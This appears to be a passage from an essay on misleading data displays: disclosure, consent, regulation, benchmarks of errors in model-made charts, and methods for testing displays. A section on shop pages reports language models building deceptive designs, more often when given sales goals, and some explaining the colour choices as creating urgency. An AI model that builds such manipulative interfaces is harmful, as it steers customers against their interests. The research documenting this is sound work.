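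Cain suggests that the advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which he calls *moral licensing*. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested both explanations in later experiments and report that either can lead advisers to give more biased advice.

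The coin jar result is weaker because students tended to underestimate the jars' value. Inflated advice therefore sometimes brought their estimates closer to the truth, and in those cases distrusting it hurt them. Because of this, Cain ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices from detailed information, and he reports similar effects on what people earned.

He also describes an experiment that is closer to showing people a number on a screen. For questions such as the population of the United States, 112 students saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect.

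Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. A patient whose doctor mentions a payment from a drug company usually can't tell whether it has affected the doctor's advice.

Disclosure laws have had mixed results. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic. A federal law in 2012 had little effect on average payments from drug companies to prescribers, but the companies paid more money to fewer doctors. These laws make payments public, so they can work by embarrassing doctors even if no patient reads the list.

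Disclosure can make the people who set a display's goals feel licensed to exaggerate, and the software can also learn to exaggerate without them. Suppose doctors learn that a display favours a sponsor's drug and begin to discount the benefit it shows. If the vendor then retrains the display on their new responses to increase prescriptions, training will favour showing a larger benefit. A vendor that discloses its goal should therefore also freeze the design or limit how far it can change.

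### People who can't refuse

Agreement means little when people have a lot to lose by refusing. A loan officer whose bank requires everyone to use the trained faces might click "I agree" to keep her job. Her click shows that the bank has informed her about the display, but not that she wanted it.

The bank may still be entitled to require the display. Airlines don't ask pilots to consent to the stall warning, and nobody thinks the warning manipulates them. An employer who can't rely on consent has to defend the display in other ways, for example with evidence that it improves decisions and leaves officers with true beliefs. Officers would also need to see the underlying file and be free to disagree with what the face shows.

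Who receives the data, and how they use it, is a separate issue. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander compare a sink that reminds children to turn off the tap with one that tells a restaurant owner which employees washed their hands. Both sinks collect similar information, but only the second sends it to someone with power over the user. A bank could use its model of an officer's biases to improve her display, or to decide whether to promote her. If she has to use the display, a rule against using the model in promotion decisions would protect her more than a consent form would.

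Loan applicants and patients are in an even weaker position because they never see the display, and the officer's or doctor's agreement can't stand in for theirs. Li and Yin's altered explanations made people's decisions less fair to women. A fully informed officer could have accepted such explanations willingly, but her consent wouldn't justify the harm to the women she turns down. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's rule about predictable outcomes covers these women, since a designer could have foreseen the harm. The two also hold that people remain responsible for what they are persuaded to do, so the officer would share the blame.

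### The pilot who agrees to the altered dial

The altered dial is the case that consent can most plausibly justify. Suppose the designer tells the pilot everything in the disclosure table, and she tries the dial in a simulator, prefers it and keeps a switch that restores the accurate reading. Like someone who sets her own alarm clock ten minutes fast, she knows the reading is wrong and wants the effect it has on her.

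Her agreement covers only the dial she tried. If the software adjusts the setting as her perception improves, she is using a display she never tested. She could reasonably agree to a range of settings, with regular checks in which she states the angle she perceives. She also needs practice on the ground in switching back to the accurate reading, because the same tilt will suddenly look smaller.

With those safeguards, it is hard to see how the dial wrongs her. Her agreement doesn't cover a co-pilot or an accident investigator, however.

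### Rules in the European Union and the United States

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers systems with this effect as well as those with this objective. A chart that only attracts clicks would rarely meet the harm condition, but an alert that led doctors to prescribe addictive drugs might.

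The EU AI Act doesn't treat awareness as a complete defence. Recital 29, in the explanatory text before the articles, recognises that people who know about a technique may still be deceived by it or unable to resist it. It also leaves room for lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy, which may have to meet standards such as explicit consent. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose.

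Articles 13 and 14 apply to high-risk systems, which include most software for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, providers must make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that describe its purpose and limits. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override its output, or decide not to use it in a particular case. A loan officer with that role would gain the right to ignore the face, but not necessarily to have it removed from her screen.

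These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The postponed rules also include Article 26, which requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work and organisations to tell people when such a system helps to make decisions about them, but doesn't require consent in either case.

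Under US federal law, some decision-support software for clinicians doesn't count as a medical device and so avoids review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To qualify, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Programs that analyse medical images don't qualify, and neither do programs that advise patients directly. Products that don't qualify fall under the FDA's rules for devices, but they aren't banned.

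The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It now says that it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, including that the clinician can see what the recommendation is based on. A trained face would probably fail that last condition, because a doctor can't tell from a worried expression which facts produced it.

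This test can miss hidden funding. A doctor could have reviewed the medical basis for Practice Fusion's pain menu herself, but she wouldn't have learned from that who paid for the menu.

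## Charts and interfaces made by language models

Staff at two companies designed Practice Fusion's pain menu together. Today anyone can get a menu or a chart from a language model in seconds with a one-sentence request, without considering what readers will conclude from it.

### How a model makes a chart

A language model usually writes a short program, and ordinary plotting software runs the program and draws the picture. If a manager at the bank types "Plot our default rate this year", the model first has to interpret "default rate" and "this year". It then finds the records, calculates a rate for each month, writes the plotting code, and adds a title and a caption. Each step can go wrong:

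| Step | Possible error | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | Answering a different question | Plotting the number of defaults instead of the rate |
| Finding the data | Using the wrong table, or inventing a value | Making up a figure for June because the records lack one |
| Calculating | Wrong filter, grouping or average | Averaging the branches' rates as if all branches were the same size |
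| Drawing | Unsuitable chart type or scale | Starting the bars at 5 percent |
| Captioning | Claiming more than the chart shows | "New screening policy cuts defaults", above a line that merely falls |

An error in calculating an average isn't visible in the finished chart. If one of a bank's two branches has 10 defaults on 100 loans and the other has 20 on 400, the bank's default rate is 30 in 500, or 6 percent. A program that averages the two branches' rates, 10 percent and 5 percent, gets 7.5 percent, and the plotting software draws a normal-looking bar at that height.

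Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts*, found errors in most of these steps when they asked eight models for charts of official Dutch statistics. One request was for the regional distribution of newborn boys and girls in the Caribbean Netherlands. GPT-4 grouped the births by year instead of by region and joined them with a line. Claude 3.5 averaged all the regions into a single result. Llama 3.1 also grouped by year and drew the two sets of bars on top of each other, hiding the boys' bar wherever it was shorter. Of the four charts the paper compares, only the one by OpenAI's o1 showed what was requested.

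In other charts, the vertical axis didn't start at zero, which exaggerated small changes. Some models, especially Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, typed values into the code instead of reading them from the dataset. The prompt contained only one sample row, so most of the typed-in values in a chart would have had to come from somewhere else.

Models also add chart elements nobody requested. When Suleymanli and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 to compare foreign and domestic turnover, it shaded the 2008–2009 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic on the chart. They present the shading as useful context, and many readers would probably agree. But it also suggests that these events caused the dips, which turnover figures alone can't establish.

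### How often the charts are wrong

Suleymanli and colleagues made 25 requests, checked each chart against 22 yes-or-no questions about its appearance, code and data, and converted the results to scores out of 10. Handling the data was the hardest part for nearly every model. Without help, o1 scored highest on it, at 7.37, and Llama 3.1 scored lowest, at 4.86. Separate search software chose the table before the model began, so some charts may have started from the wrong table. The software ranked the intended table first for only 36 percent of requests, although most of its other choices contained the requested data or something similar.

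Someone who wants to know how often she can rely on a chart needs the share of charts with no serious error, which the average scores don't give. A score of 7 out of 10 doesn't mean that 70 percent of the charts were right, because a chart with a serious error can still score well. Claude 3.5's chart of births passed 19 of the 22 checks, even though it showed no regions and so couldn't answer the question.

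The best results came from Claude 3.7, which could run its code, look at the resulting chart and revise it. It scored 9.43 for data. Suleymanli and colleagues credit the feedback loop, but they report no scores for Claude 3.7 without it, so some of the gain may come from the newer model. Models also sometimes misjudge charts. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026), researchers corrected the faults in 285 charts, and GPT-5.2, Gemini-3 and Claude-4.5 each reported at least 250 misleading features that weren't there.

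#### Charts from long documents

*DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a harder task. A model had to find numbers in scientific papers, company filings or market reports, calculate new quantities from them, and plot the results. It also had to list both the extracted and the calculated numbers, so that the researchers could see where an error began. Five experts prepared and checked the correct answers for 1,482 such tasks.

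The number scores run from 0 to 1. A model gets 1 if it lists exactly the right numbers, and loses points both for missing some and for adding wrong ones. For the visual score, another model looks at the chart and answers yes-or-no questions about whether it matches the request and a reference chart. In one test, eight models received companies' complete annual filings. The four closed models scored as follows on 50 tasks:

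| Model | Code produced a chart | Extracted numbers | Calculated numbers | Visual checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 100% | 0.17 | 0.12 | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 0.44 | 0.32 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 46% |

Claude 4.5 Opus produced a chart every time but scored only 0.12 on the numbers it calculated for those charts. A manager using it would always have seen a chart, even when the numbers were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro often produced no chart, which is inconvenient but not misleading.

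Much of the difficulty came from the length of the filings. The eight models' average score for extracted numbers was 0.39 when they received only the tables they needed and 0.17 when they received full filings. For calculated numbers, the score fell from 0.25 with only the tables to 0.14 with full filings. Relevant tables may have been cut off because the filings were too long for some models, or the models may have failed to find them among the notes and accounting details.

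These scores are rough. The scoring program matches numbers without checking their labels, so a model that plots 2022 revenue as 2023 revenue can still get credit. It can also score models too low. On the market reports, the models averaged 0.15 for extracted numbers and 0.28 for calculated ones, although the calculated numbers should depend on the extracted ones. The models probably used some numbers that they left out of their lists.

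Tang and colleagues conclude that charts which look right often hide wrong data, because average visual scores on the market reports were higher than average number scores. But these are different kinds of score, and comparing their averages can't show how many good-looking charts had wrong numbers. They would need to report how many of the charts that passed the visual checks had an error in the data.

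Models made drawing errors even when they didn't have to prepare the data. Tang and colleagues gave four models the same prepared data and asked them only to draw the chart. GPT-5.2 passed 52 percent of the visual checks when it wrote the chart in Python and 57 percent when it wrote it as a web page.

The closed models in these tests date from 2025, and nobody seems to have published comparable scores for the models their developers have released since.

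#### Errors that readers can catch

In August 2025 OpenAI presented its GPT-5 model with a bar chart of scores on a coding test. Bars labelled 69.1 percent and 30.8 percent were the same height, and a bar labelled 52.8 percent was taller than both. By Tufte's measure, the two equal bars have a lie factor of zero, because their heights show no difference although one score is 124 percent higher than the other. There is no public evidence that a language model drew the chart.

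Viewers noticed the mistake quickly because the labels were legible and contradicted the bars. They couldn't have caught a wrong average this way, since the label and the bar would have matched. Printing values on a chart therefore helps readers catch drawing errors, but to check the values themselves, they need the source numbers and the calculation. Tang and colleagues required the models to list both, but ordinary users rarely see them.

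### Shop pages that steer customers

A model that writes plotting code can also write buttons, menus and sign-up forms. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, asked four models for 1,080 parts of online shops, such as shopping carts, product lists and membership forms. Designers examined each one for *deceptive designs*, also called dark patterns, which push users into actions that benefit the company at the users' expense. The designers found at least one in 55.8 percent of the parts and two or more in 30.6 percent.

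Some of these designs resemble the true but misleading charts described earlier. In 24 cases, a product list showed high ratings without showing how many people gave them. A rating of 4.9 stars might be correct but come from only three customers. Other designs, such as a shopping cart that didn't let customers remove an item, took away a choice.

Chen and colleagues also varied the instructions. One version gave the model nine business goals, including maximising sales and minimising abandoned carts, but didn't mention deception. Another gave seven principles of usable design, such as clear feedback, and a third gave no goals.

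| Instructions | Parts with a deceptive design |
|---|---|
| Usable design | 46.7% |
| No goals | 52.5% |
| Business goals | 68.3% |

The increase with business goals is statistically significant, while the decrease with usable design could be due to chance. A shop owner who asks only for fewer abandoned carts may therefore get a cart that is hard to leave. She would have chosen the system goal but not the method, like the news site's managers who had an axis start wherever it drew the most clicks.

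How alarming the 55.8 percent is depends on what counts as deceptive. About a fifth of the instances were colours meant to influence people, such as a red button. The designers also read the models' explanations of their work, and they might have considered a red button ordinary without an explanation that the colour was meant to create urgency. Missing privacy policies made up another tenth, though a real shop might have put the policy elsewhere on the page. No customers used the designs, so the study can't show how many people they would have misled.

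The study by Chen and colleagues also can't show whether models are worse than human designers, because it compares its results with an earlier survey of about 11,000 shopping sites only by type of deceptive design. Social pressure, such as a low-stock message, made up 91 percent of the deceptive designs on human-designed sites and 14 percent of those by models. Models relied more on colour, prominence and missing information.

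In a smaller follow-up, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the problem with better instructions, using the same six kinds of component. Deceptive designs appeared in 54.2 percent of components when the instructions gave no goals, 48.6 percent when they told the models to avoid deceptive designs, and 38.9 percent when they listed human values such as privacy and informed consent. The differences were not statistically significant overall. All of the improvement from listing values came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 22 deceptive components to 11, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 17.

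The main study tested four models. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate, at 46.3 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 60.7 percent. The other two were GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta. Chen and colleagues did not test any Claude models, and no similar audit of newer models appears to have been published.

### Pictures that make a wrong answer convincing

A display can also show how a model reached its answer. In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) built a program called LinkQ that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. The model turns the user's question into a formal database query. To help people check the model's work, LinkQ shows a diagram of the stage the model has reached, a drawing of the query, and a table explaining the terms in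 it.

Fourteen practitioners who had worked with knowledge graphs and language models used LinkQ while thinking aloud. The researchers told them that LinkQ would sometimes be wrong and showed them an unexpected result. The screen also displayed warning icons beside text written by the model. LinkQ tended to get some of the questions wrong.

Participants often believed false answers anyway, and often cited the visualisations and the model's explanations as their reasons. When LinkQ gave *Gladiator* as the winner of the 2023 Academy Award for Best Picture, one participant remembered that the film was old but wondered whether its sequel had won. When LinkQ wrongly found no security vulnerabilities for Google Chrome, another reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none.

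Li and colleagues suspect that the stage diagram, the participants' favourite, did the most harm. It could show correctly that the model had searched the database, written a query and summarised the results, without showing that the query was the right one. People with more experience of knowledge graphs looked at the drawing of the query instead, and tended to trust the answer if the drawing resembled the query they would have written. One was certain that the answer would be correct before he had run the query.

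The study had no group without the visualisations, so it can't show that they caused the misplaced trust. Participants might have believed a plain text answer just as readily. Li and colleagues also don't report how many people accepted false answers, and three of the 14 had helped with LinkQ's early design. Half of the participants did check answers by following links to the database entries, which the interface made easy. Unlike the diagram, which only gave evidence about the process, those links gave them independent evidence about the answer.

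### Which alterations experts accept

Image-generating models can change a finished picture directly, for example by relighting it or smoothing a rough surface. For *May (A)I Beautify Your Visualization?*, Borkiewicz, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 people about such changes to three-dimensional scientific images. The respondents were 51 visualisation researchers and practitioners and 44 scientists who make or use visualisations.

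Participants saw 15 alterations to a scene with a teapot and rated, from 0 to 5, how acceptable each would be in a scientific visualisation. If a person made the change, average ratings were highest for moving the camera (3.38), smoothing (3.27) and lighting (3.19), and lowest for changing an object's shape (1.40), adding a feature (1.61), removing one (1.62) and changing its position (1.71).

Participants found smoothing much more acceptable than camera blur, even though smoothing alters the data and blur doesn't. Borkiewicz and colleagues conclude that people care less about whether a change alters the data than about how it affects viewers' understanding. Kindlmann and Scheidegger make a similar defence of smoothed curves, which alter the sample but give a better idea of the population.

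The participants then rated the same 15 pictures again, imagining that an AI system had made the changes. Every average rating was lower, though the order of the pictures stayed much the same. In their comments, people said they expected a human designer to understand the subject and be accountable for the result, and feared that an AI system would invent details. However, everyone rated the human version before the AI version, so some may have lowered their second ratings because the survey invited a comparison.

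Acceptance of AI-enhanced images also depended on where they would appear, averaging 2.21 for social media and 0.96 for research papers on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants considered it very important that someone disclose the use of AI (3.44) and that an expert check the image (3.43). They cared more about what had changed and why (3.37) than about details of the AI process (2.42). When asked whether they would use an AI tool to enhance their visualisations, 27 said yes, 51 said maybe and 13 said no.

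These ratings are professional opinions about one example of each change. They don't show which changes mislead people, and an expert who approves of smoothing may not know what a museum visitor would infer from a smoothed image.

### What the developers' rules require

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude never to try to create a false impression, including through technically true statements, misleading framing or selective emphasis. Starting a chart of falling default rates in May to leave out January figures that don't fit the trend is a clear case of selective emphasis.

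In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI's default rule is that a model shouldn't mislead the user, either by making false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would change the user's understanding. OpenAI mentions selective emphasis in a separate rule against steering users towards a model's own agenda. OpenAI didn't write these rules specifically for charts, but a chart can break them as easily as a sentence can.

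Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules treat a persuasive chart differently depending on who will read it. If the branch manager asks for the chart that begins in May to impress head office, she already knows about January, so the model isn't misleading her. Anthropic doesn't count a persuasive essay as dishonest when the user has asked for one, because there is a shared understanding that it isn't Claude's own view. Anthropic's rules about harm cover whether Claude should help to mislead someone else. OpenAI also allows its models to write persuasive material on request. Under either set of rules, a model could reasonably draw the chart and point out that the rate was lower in January, though head office might see the chart without that warning.

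The answer changes if the reader is the model's own user. A lender might build a loan-comparison assistant on Claude and instruct it to present the lender's products favourably. Anthropic lets such businesses, which it calls *operators*, restrict what Claude discusses but not turn it against the users it is serving. A chart clearly labelled as covering only the lender's own loans would probably be acceptable, but it would be unacceptable to cut off an axis to make a rival's 6 percent rate look twice the lender's 5 percent, even with both rates printed on the chart.

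OpenAI also has a default against misleading users, but under the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, explicit instructions could override that default, within the document's other limits. Anthropic's rule protects the borrower more firmly on this point.

Both companies' honesty rules mainly concern what a model tries to do, so they don't cover most of the errors that Tang and Suleymanli and their colleagues measured. An instruction to be honest won't stop a model from averaging the wrong numbers by mistake. The shop pages are harder to classify because nobody asked for deception, but some of the models' explanations gave creating urgency and increasing sales as the reasons for choosing a colour.

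No published evaluation appears to test either company's rules on charts or interfaces. Chen and colleagues come closest, since the business goals in their study resemble instructions an operator might give. They found deceptive designs in 55.9 percent of the parts made by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but they used a general list of such designs instead of the Model Spec to judge them. *ChartAttack* asked models outright for misleading charts, so it can't show whether a model would produce one when a lender asks only for a favourable comparison.

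## How to check that a display does not create false beliefs

A bank can test much of a display before any loan officer sees it. Software can alter a loan file and compare the pictures produced before and after the change, or check a chart against a list of design rules. These tests check only how the display turns data into a picture. An officer can still draw a false conclusion from a display that passes all of them, so the bank also has to find out what officers believe after looking at it.

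### Checks on the mapping

#### Reading features back

In a reconstruction test, a tester picks the facts that matter for the decision, hides the input, and tries to recover each fact from the display. Testers should score each fact separately, because a display can preserve one and lose another, as the trained faces did with the interest rate and the debt-to-income ratio.

If a capable program can't recover a fact from a display, a person probably can't either. But a program can recover facts that people can't, such as the fields of a loan file printed as a barcode. The tester has to repeat the test with people, for instance by showing loan officers only a face and asking whether the applicant has heavy debts. Even then, the test covers only the facts on the tester's list. An officer who gets the interest rate right may also believe the applicant is old because the face looks elderly, when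 the face's age represented length of employment.

#### Changing the data

Programmers often can't say what a program's correct output is, but they can say how the output should respond to a change in the input. *Metamorphic testing* checks that response. McNutt and colleagues cite researchers who tested compilers for graphics code by adding instructions that should not change the rendered picture. The researchers found more than 60 bugs by looking for pictures that did change.

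McNutt and colleagues applied the method to charts, using Kindlmann and Scheidegger's algebraic conditions to decide what should change. Their prototype runs four tests:

- *Shuffle* reorders the rows of data. The picture should stay the same, and if it doesn't, some marks are probably covering others.
- *Bootstrap* draws new samples, with repeats, from the records behind each bar. The order of the bars should survive.
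- *Contract records* cuts every group down to the size of the smallest one. The order should survive this too.
- *Randomize* reassigns the values to the bars at random. This time the chart should change, because a real difference between groups would disappear.

Suppose one branch lost $1,000 on each of four bad loans and $16,000 on a fifth, an average of $4,000, while another lost $3,000 on each of five. The first branch has the taller bar. But about 33 percent of bootstrap samples of its loans leave out the $16,000 loss, and its bar then falls to $1,000, below the second branch's. The test would show that the ranking depends on a single loan, which nobody could see from the bars.

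McNutt and colleagues ran all the tests except shuffling on 600 simulated datasets. As they added outliers, increased the spread or shrank one of the groups, the bars generally became less stable, as they should. The researchers did not settle how unstable a chart must be before software should warn its reader.

The bank could test its faces in the same way. It could raise an applicant's debt ratio from 10 to 60 percent, leave everything else alone, and see whether the face changes noticeably. It could also take two faces that look very different and check that the applicants' files differ in something important.

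Metamorphic tests miss distortions that vary consistently with the data. A chart with an upside-down axis would pass all four tests, so McNutt and colleagues recommend checking the chart's code for that fault instead. They also doubt that software can easily detect the effects of a slanted title or of what a reader has already heard about the subject.

#### Chart linters

A *linter* is a program that checks something against fixed rules, such as "bars start at zero". *Is this chart lying to me?* tests a linter that looks for six faults in a chart's axes. On computer-generated charts, when the linter was given the exact axis positions, 99.7 percent of its warnings were correct. It caught only 52.2 percent of the misleading charts, because the collection contained 12 kinds of fault and the linter looks for only six.

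Charts on the web are usually images, so another program had to read the axes before the linter could check them. That program was trained on computer-generated charts and read real ones poorly. Using its output, the linter caught only 20.4 percent of misleading charts, and 63.1 percent of its warnings were correct. About 69 percent of the real charts in the collection were misleading, so random warnings would have been correct more often.

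Linters work best when the designer still has the data and the code. Even then, a rule can be wrong for a particular chart, as "bars start at zero" is for a chart of a patient's temperature. The absence of a warning can also mislead. McNutt and colleagues cite a system that showed automatic notes beside charts, and its users tended to take the presence or absence of a note as praise or criticism.

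#### Explanation images

Some displays highlight the parts of a photograph or scan that supposedly led a model to its classification. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's learned settings with random numbers, which destroyed its ability to classify, and then drew the highlights again. Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced almost the same picture, so their highlights can't have depended much on what the network had learned. They mostly traced edges in the photograph.

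Passing this test proves little, because random speckles would also change from one drawing to the next. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative highlights can score well on such checks.

### Automatic detectors

Models that accept images can check for a wider range of faults than a linter can. An early study, *How Good (Or Bad) Are LLMs at Detecting Misleading Visualizations?* (Lo and Qu, 2024), tested four such models, including versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Accuracy fell as the prompt listed more kinds of fault.

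*Is this chart lying to me?* introduced Misviz, a larger test with 2,604 real charts. Many of the misleading charts come from websites that collect bad charts, and the ones that aren't misleading come from a forum for attractive charts. A detector has to identify which charts are misleading and what faults they have.

| Detector | Correct verdicts | Misleading charts caught | All faults named correctly |
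|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84.1% | 94.3% | 53.6% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 90.1% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3% | 86.5% | 26.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 54.0% | 68.4% | 29.7% |
| Classifier trained on computer-generated charts | 72.8% | 92.0% | 12.3% |

A program that called every chart misleading would score about 69 percent in the first column, and only the two OpenAI models did much better. Both also raised many false alarms. Judging by its scores, GPT-4.1 flagged nearly 40 percent of the sound charts. On a website where 50 of every 1,000 charts mislead, a detector with the same error rates would catch 47 of the 50 but also flag about 365 sound charts, so only about one warning in nine would be correct.

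The researchers examined 30 of GPT-4.1's mistakes on the real charts. In 14, it had misapplied the definition of a fault, for example by reporting two vertical axes on charts that merely had several lines. In another ten, it had misjudged the size of an element such as a bar or a pie slice. Misviz covers only design faults, so a high score wouldn't show that a detector could catch the chart of falling default rates that begins in May.

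#### Models that read the charts themselves

A model can recognise misleading charts when asked to look for them and still be misled by them when asked an ordinary question. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) provides more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions about misleading charts, covering 21 kinds of fault. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) found that models' accuracy on such charts fell, on average, to the level of guessing. Accuracy improved by up to 19.6 percentage points when the models worked from an extracted table of the data or from a redrawn chart.

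A wrong answer about a misleading chart doesn't prove that the design caused it, because the model might also have misread a sound chart. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, therefore drew 800 datasets twice, once properly and once with a misleading design, and asked ten models the same question about both. The models answered on a seven-point scale. If G is the right answer, O the answer for the proper chart and M the answer for the misleading one, then

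deception score = average of |M − G| − |O − G|

Each pair of charts is scored by subtracting the model's error on the proper chart from its error on the misleading one. If the right answer is 3 and a model answers 4 for the proper chart and 6 for the misleading one, the score is 3 − 1 = 2. GPT-4o averaged 1.97 on charts with an upside-down axis, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.18. Gemini's average over all eight kinds of fault was 0.099, and it fell to 0.024 when the model first wrote out the chart's structure and data. Mahbub and colleagues didn't tell the model that a chart might be misleading, but their template included an optional space for "visual warnings", which may have served as a hint.

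The most recent results concern web agents, which are models that operate a browser for a user. In *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents 140 office tasks, such as choosing which region should get priority. Each task had two versions, one with a sound chart and one with a misleading chart. Average success fell from 77.4 percent with the sound charts to 43.2 percent with the misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with the misleading charts, but its success rate still fell from 85.0 to 54.3 percent.

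Agents failed the misleading version of 689 tasks that they had completed with the sound chart. In 616 of these, they took the wrong action that the chart suggested. Each agent apparently tried each version only once, so ordinary variation between attempts may explain some of the failures, but it wouldn't lead agents to the suggested action so often. In a test of six agents, a general warning about misleading charts raised the success rate only from 40.8 to 45.6 percent.

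Models are doubtful substitutes for human readers in a test, both because of these results and because models and people are misled by different designs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.01 on cut-off axes, meaning they did not increase its errors. Going by Yang and colleagues' studies of human readers, a bank that used Gemini as its test reader would approve charts that mislead most of its staff.

### Context lines and the trust they create

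The result of a test depends heavily on what the tester measures, as an experiment by Nadib and colleagues shows. They studied guardrails, the comparison lines that software adds to a persuasive chart. They chose countries and shares with middling to poor records and captioned the charts with claims such as "one of the best investments". Each participant saw one chart without guardrails and two with them.

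Guardrails reduced the average error in people's estimates of rank, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 5.3 points for COVID-19 charts and 3.25 points for share prices. They also raised trust by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but randomly chosen lines raised it about as much as lines chosen to represent the whole dataset.

Another version showed similar countries or companies picked by a language model. Germany, for instance, appeared with France, the Netherlands, Austria, Sweden and Denmark. For COVID-19, people trusted these charts more than charts with random lines, but they judged rank less accurately than people who saw no guardrails. The similar countries represented the world as a whole poorly. A tester who had collected only trust ratings would have recommended the version that left people with the least accurate beliefs. Wu and colleagues similarly criticise research on charts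 that show uncertainty for often relying on measures such as satisfaction and confidence, which may have no clear relation, or even an inverse one, to how well people use the information.

### Asking people what they believe

*Belief elicitation* means asking users what they believe after they see a display and scoring their answers. A loan officer might estimate the probability that an applicant will default. If the bank pays her for good estimates, it needs a *proper scoring rule*, one under which she earns the most on average by reporting what she believes.

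One such rule gives a penalty equal to the squared distance between her report and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. A simpler rule would use the plain distance. Suppose the officer believes that the risk is 35 percent:

| Her report | Average squared penalty | Average plain penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 35% | 0.228 | 0.455 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 |
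| 100% | 0.650 | 0.650 |

An officer whose real estimate is 35 percent gets the lowest squared penalty by reporting 35 percent. The plain penalty is lowest when she reports zero, so she would hide her real estimate if she understood that rule.

Wu and colleagues point out that the payoffs of any decision can serve as a proper scoring rule if software takes the best action for the belief a person reports. An officer loses nothing by reporting honestly under this rule. But the rule, like a log of approvals and refusals, doesn't distinguish a belief of 35 percent from one of 90 percent, because both lead to the same action. Testers therefore need a finer rule, such as the squared penalty.

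The bank should also ask about other beliefs a display may create. For example, it could ask whether the applicant's pay is falling or what a worried expression stands for.

#### Comparing displays

To find out whether a display caused a belief, the bank can randomly assign officers to the original or the altered version and give both groups the same files. Reddy and colleagues randomized in a similar way to train PICO. Random assignment rules out practice as an explanation for any difference, which testing the same people before and after a change can't do. But comparing the groups shows only how they differ, so the bank also needs to check their beliefs against the right answers, in case both displays mislead.

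Hilgard and colleagues swapped the displayed faces among applicants and measured accuracy, but a tester could also record officers' beliefs. If officers were just as confident with swapped faces, their confidence wouldn't depend on whether the face belonged to the applicant.

Testers should also ask officers to make a different kind of decision with the display. If it was trained for approvals, officers could use it to set an interest rate or a credit limit. An officer who has learned only when to refuse will have trouble with this task.

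The bank needs to test both new and regular users, because new users may misread a display that regular users understand, and regular users may have stopped looking at the file. It also needs to test the regular users again after it removes the display.

Finally, the test should include many cases that the system gets wrong. If the system is right 97 percent of the time, a random sample of 100 cases will contain about three errors, too few to show whether officers notice them. The bank can include 50 known errors among 100 test cases and weight the results to match the system's actual error rate. It shouldn't tell officers the proportion, since they will be more suspicious than usual if they expect many errors.

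### Where the information gets lost

When officers do badly with a display, it may lack the information they needed, or they may have failed to use what it showed. Wu and colleagues' rational-agent benchmark distinguishes between these explanations by comparing people with an ideal reader.

In the loan example, an ideal reader earns the bank $250 per application without a display and $440 with a line chart that shows whether an applicant's income is falling. If average income is unrelated to the risk of default, an ideal reader would still earn $250 with a bar that shows only that average. Wu and colleagues call the $190 difference between the best display in the test and a less informative one *information loss*, which officers could not recover through any amount of training.

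An analyst can find out what officers took from the line chart by treating their answers as a signal. She measures how often each answer goes with a default, then calculates how much an ideal decision-maker could earn from the answers alone.

| Display and officers | Ideal reader of the display | Ideal use of the officers' answers | What the officers earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bar, read correctly | $250 | $250 | $250 |
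| Line chart, but officers miss half the falls | $440 | $345 | $345 |
| Line chart, but officers put the risk at 18 percent for a fall and 12 percent otherwise | $440 | $440 | $250 |

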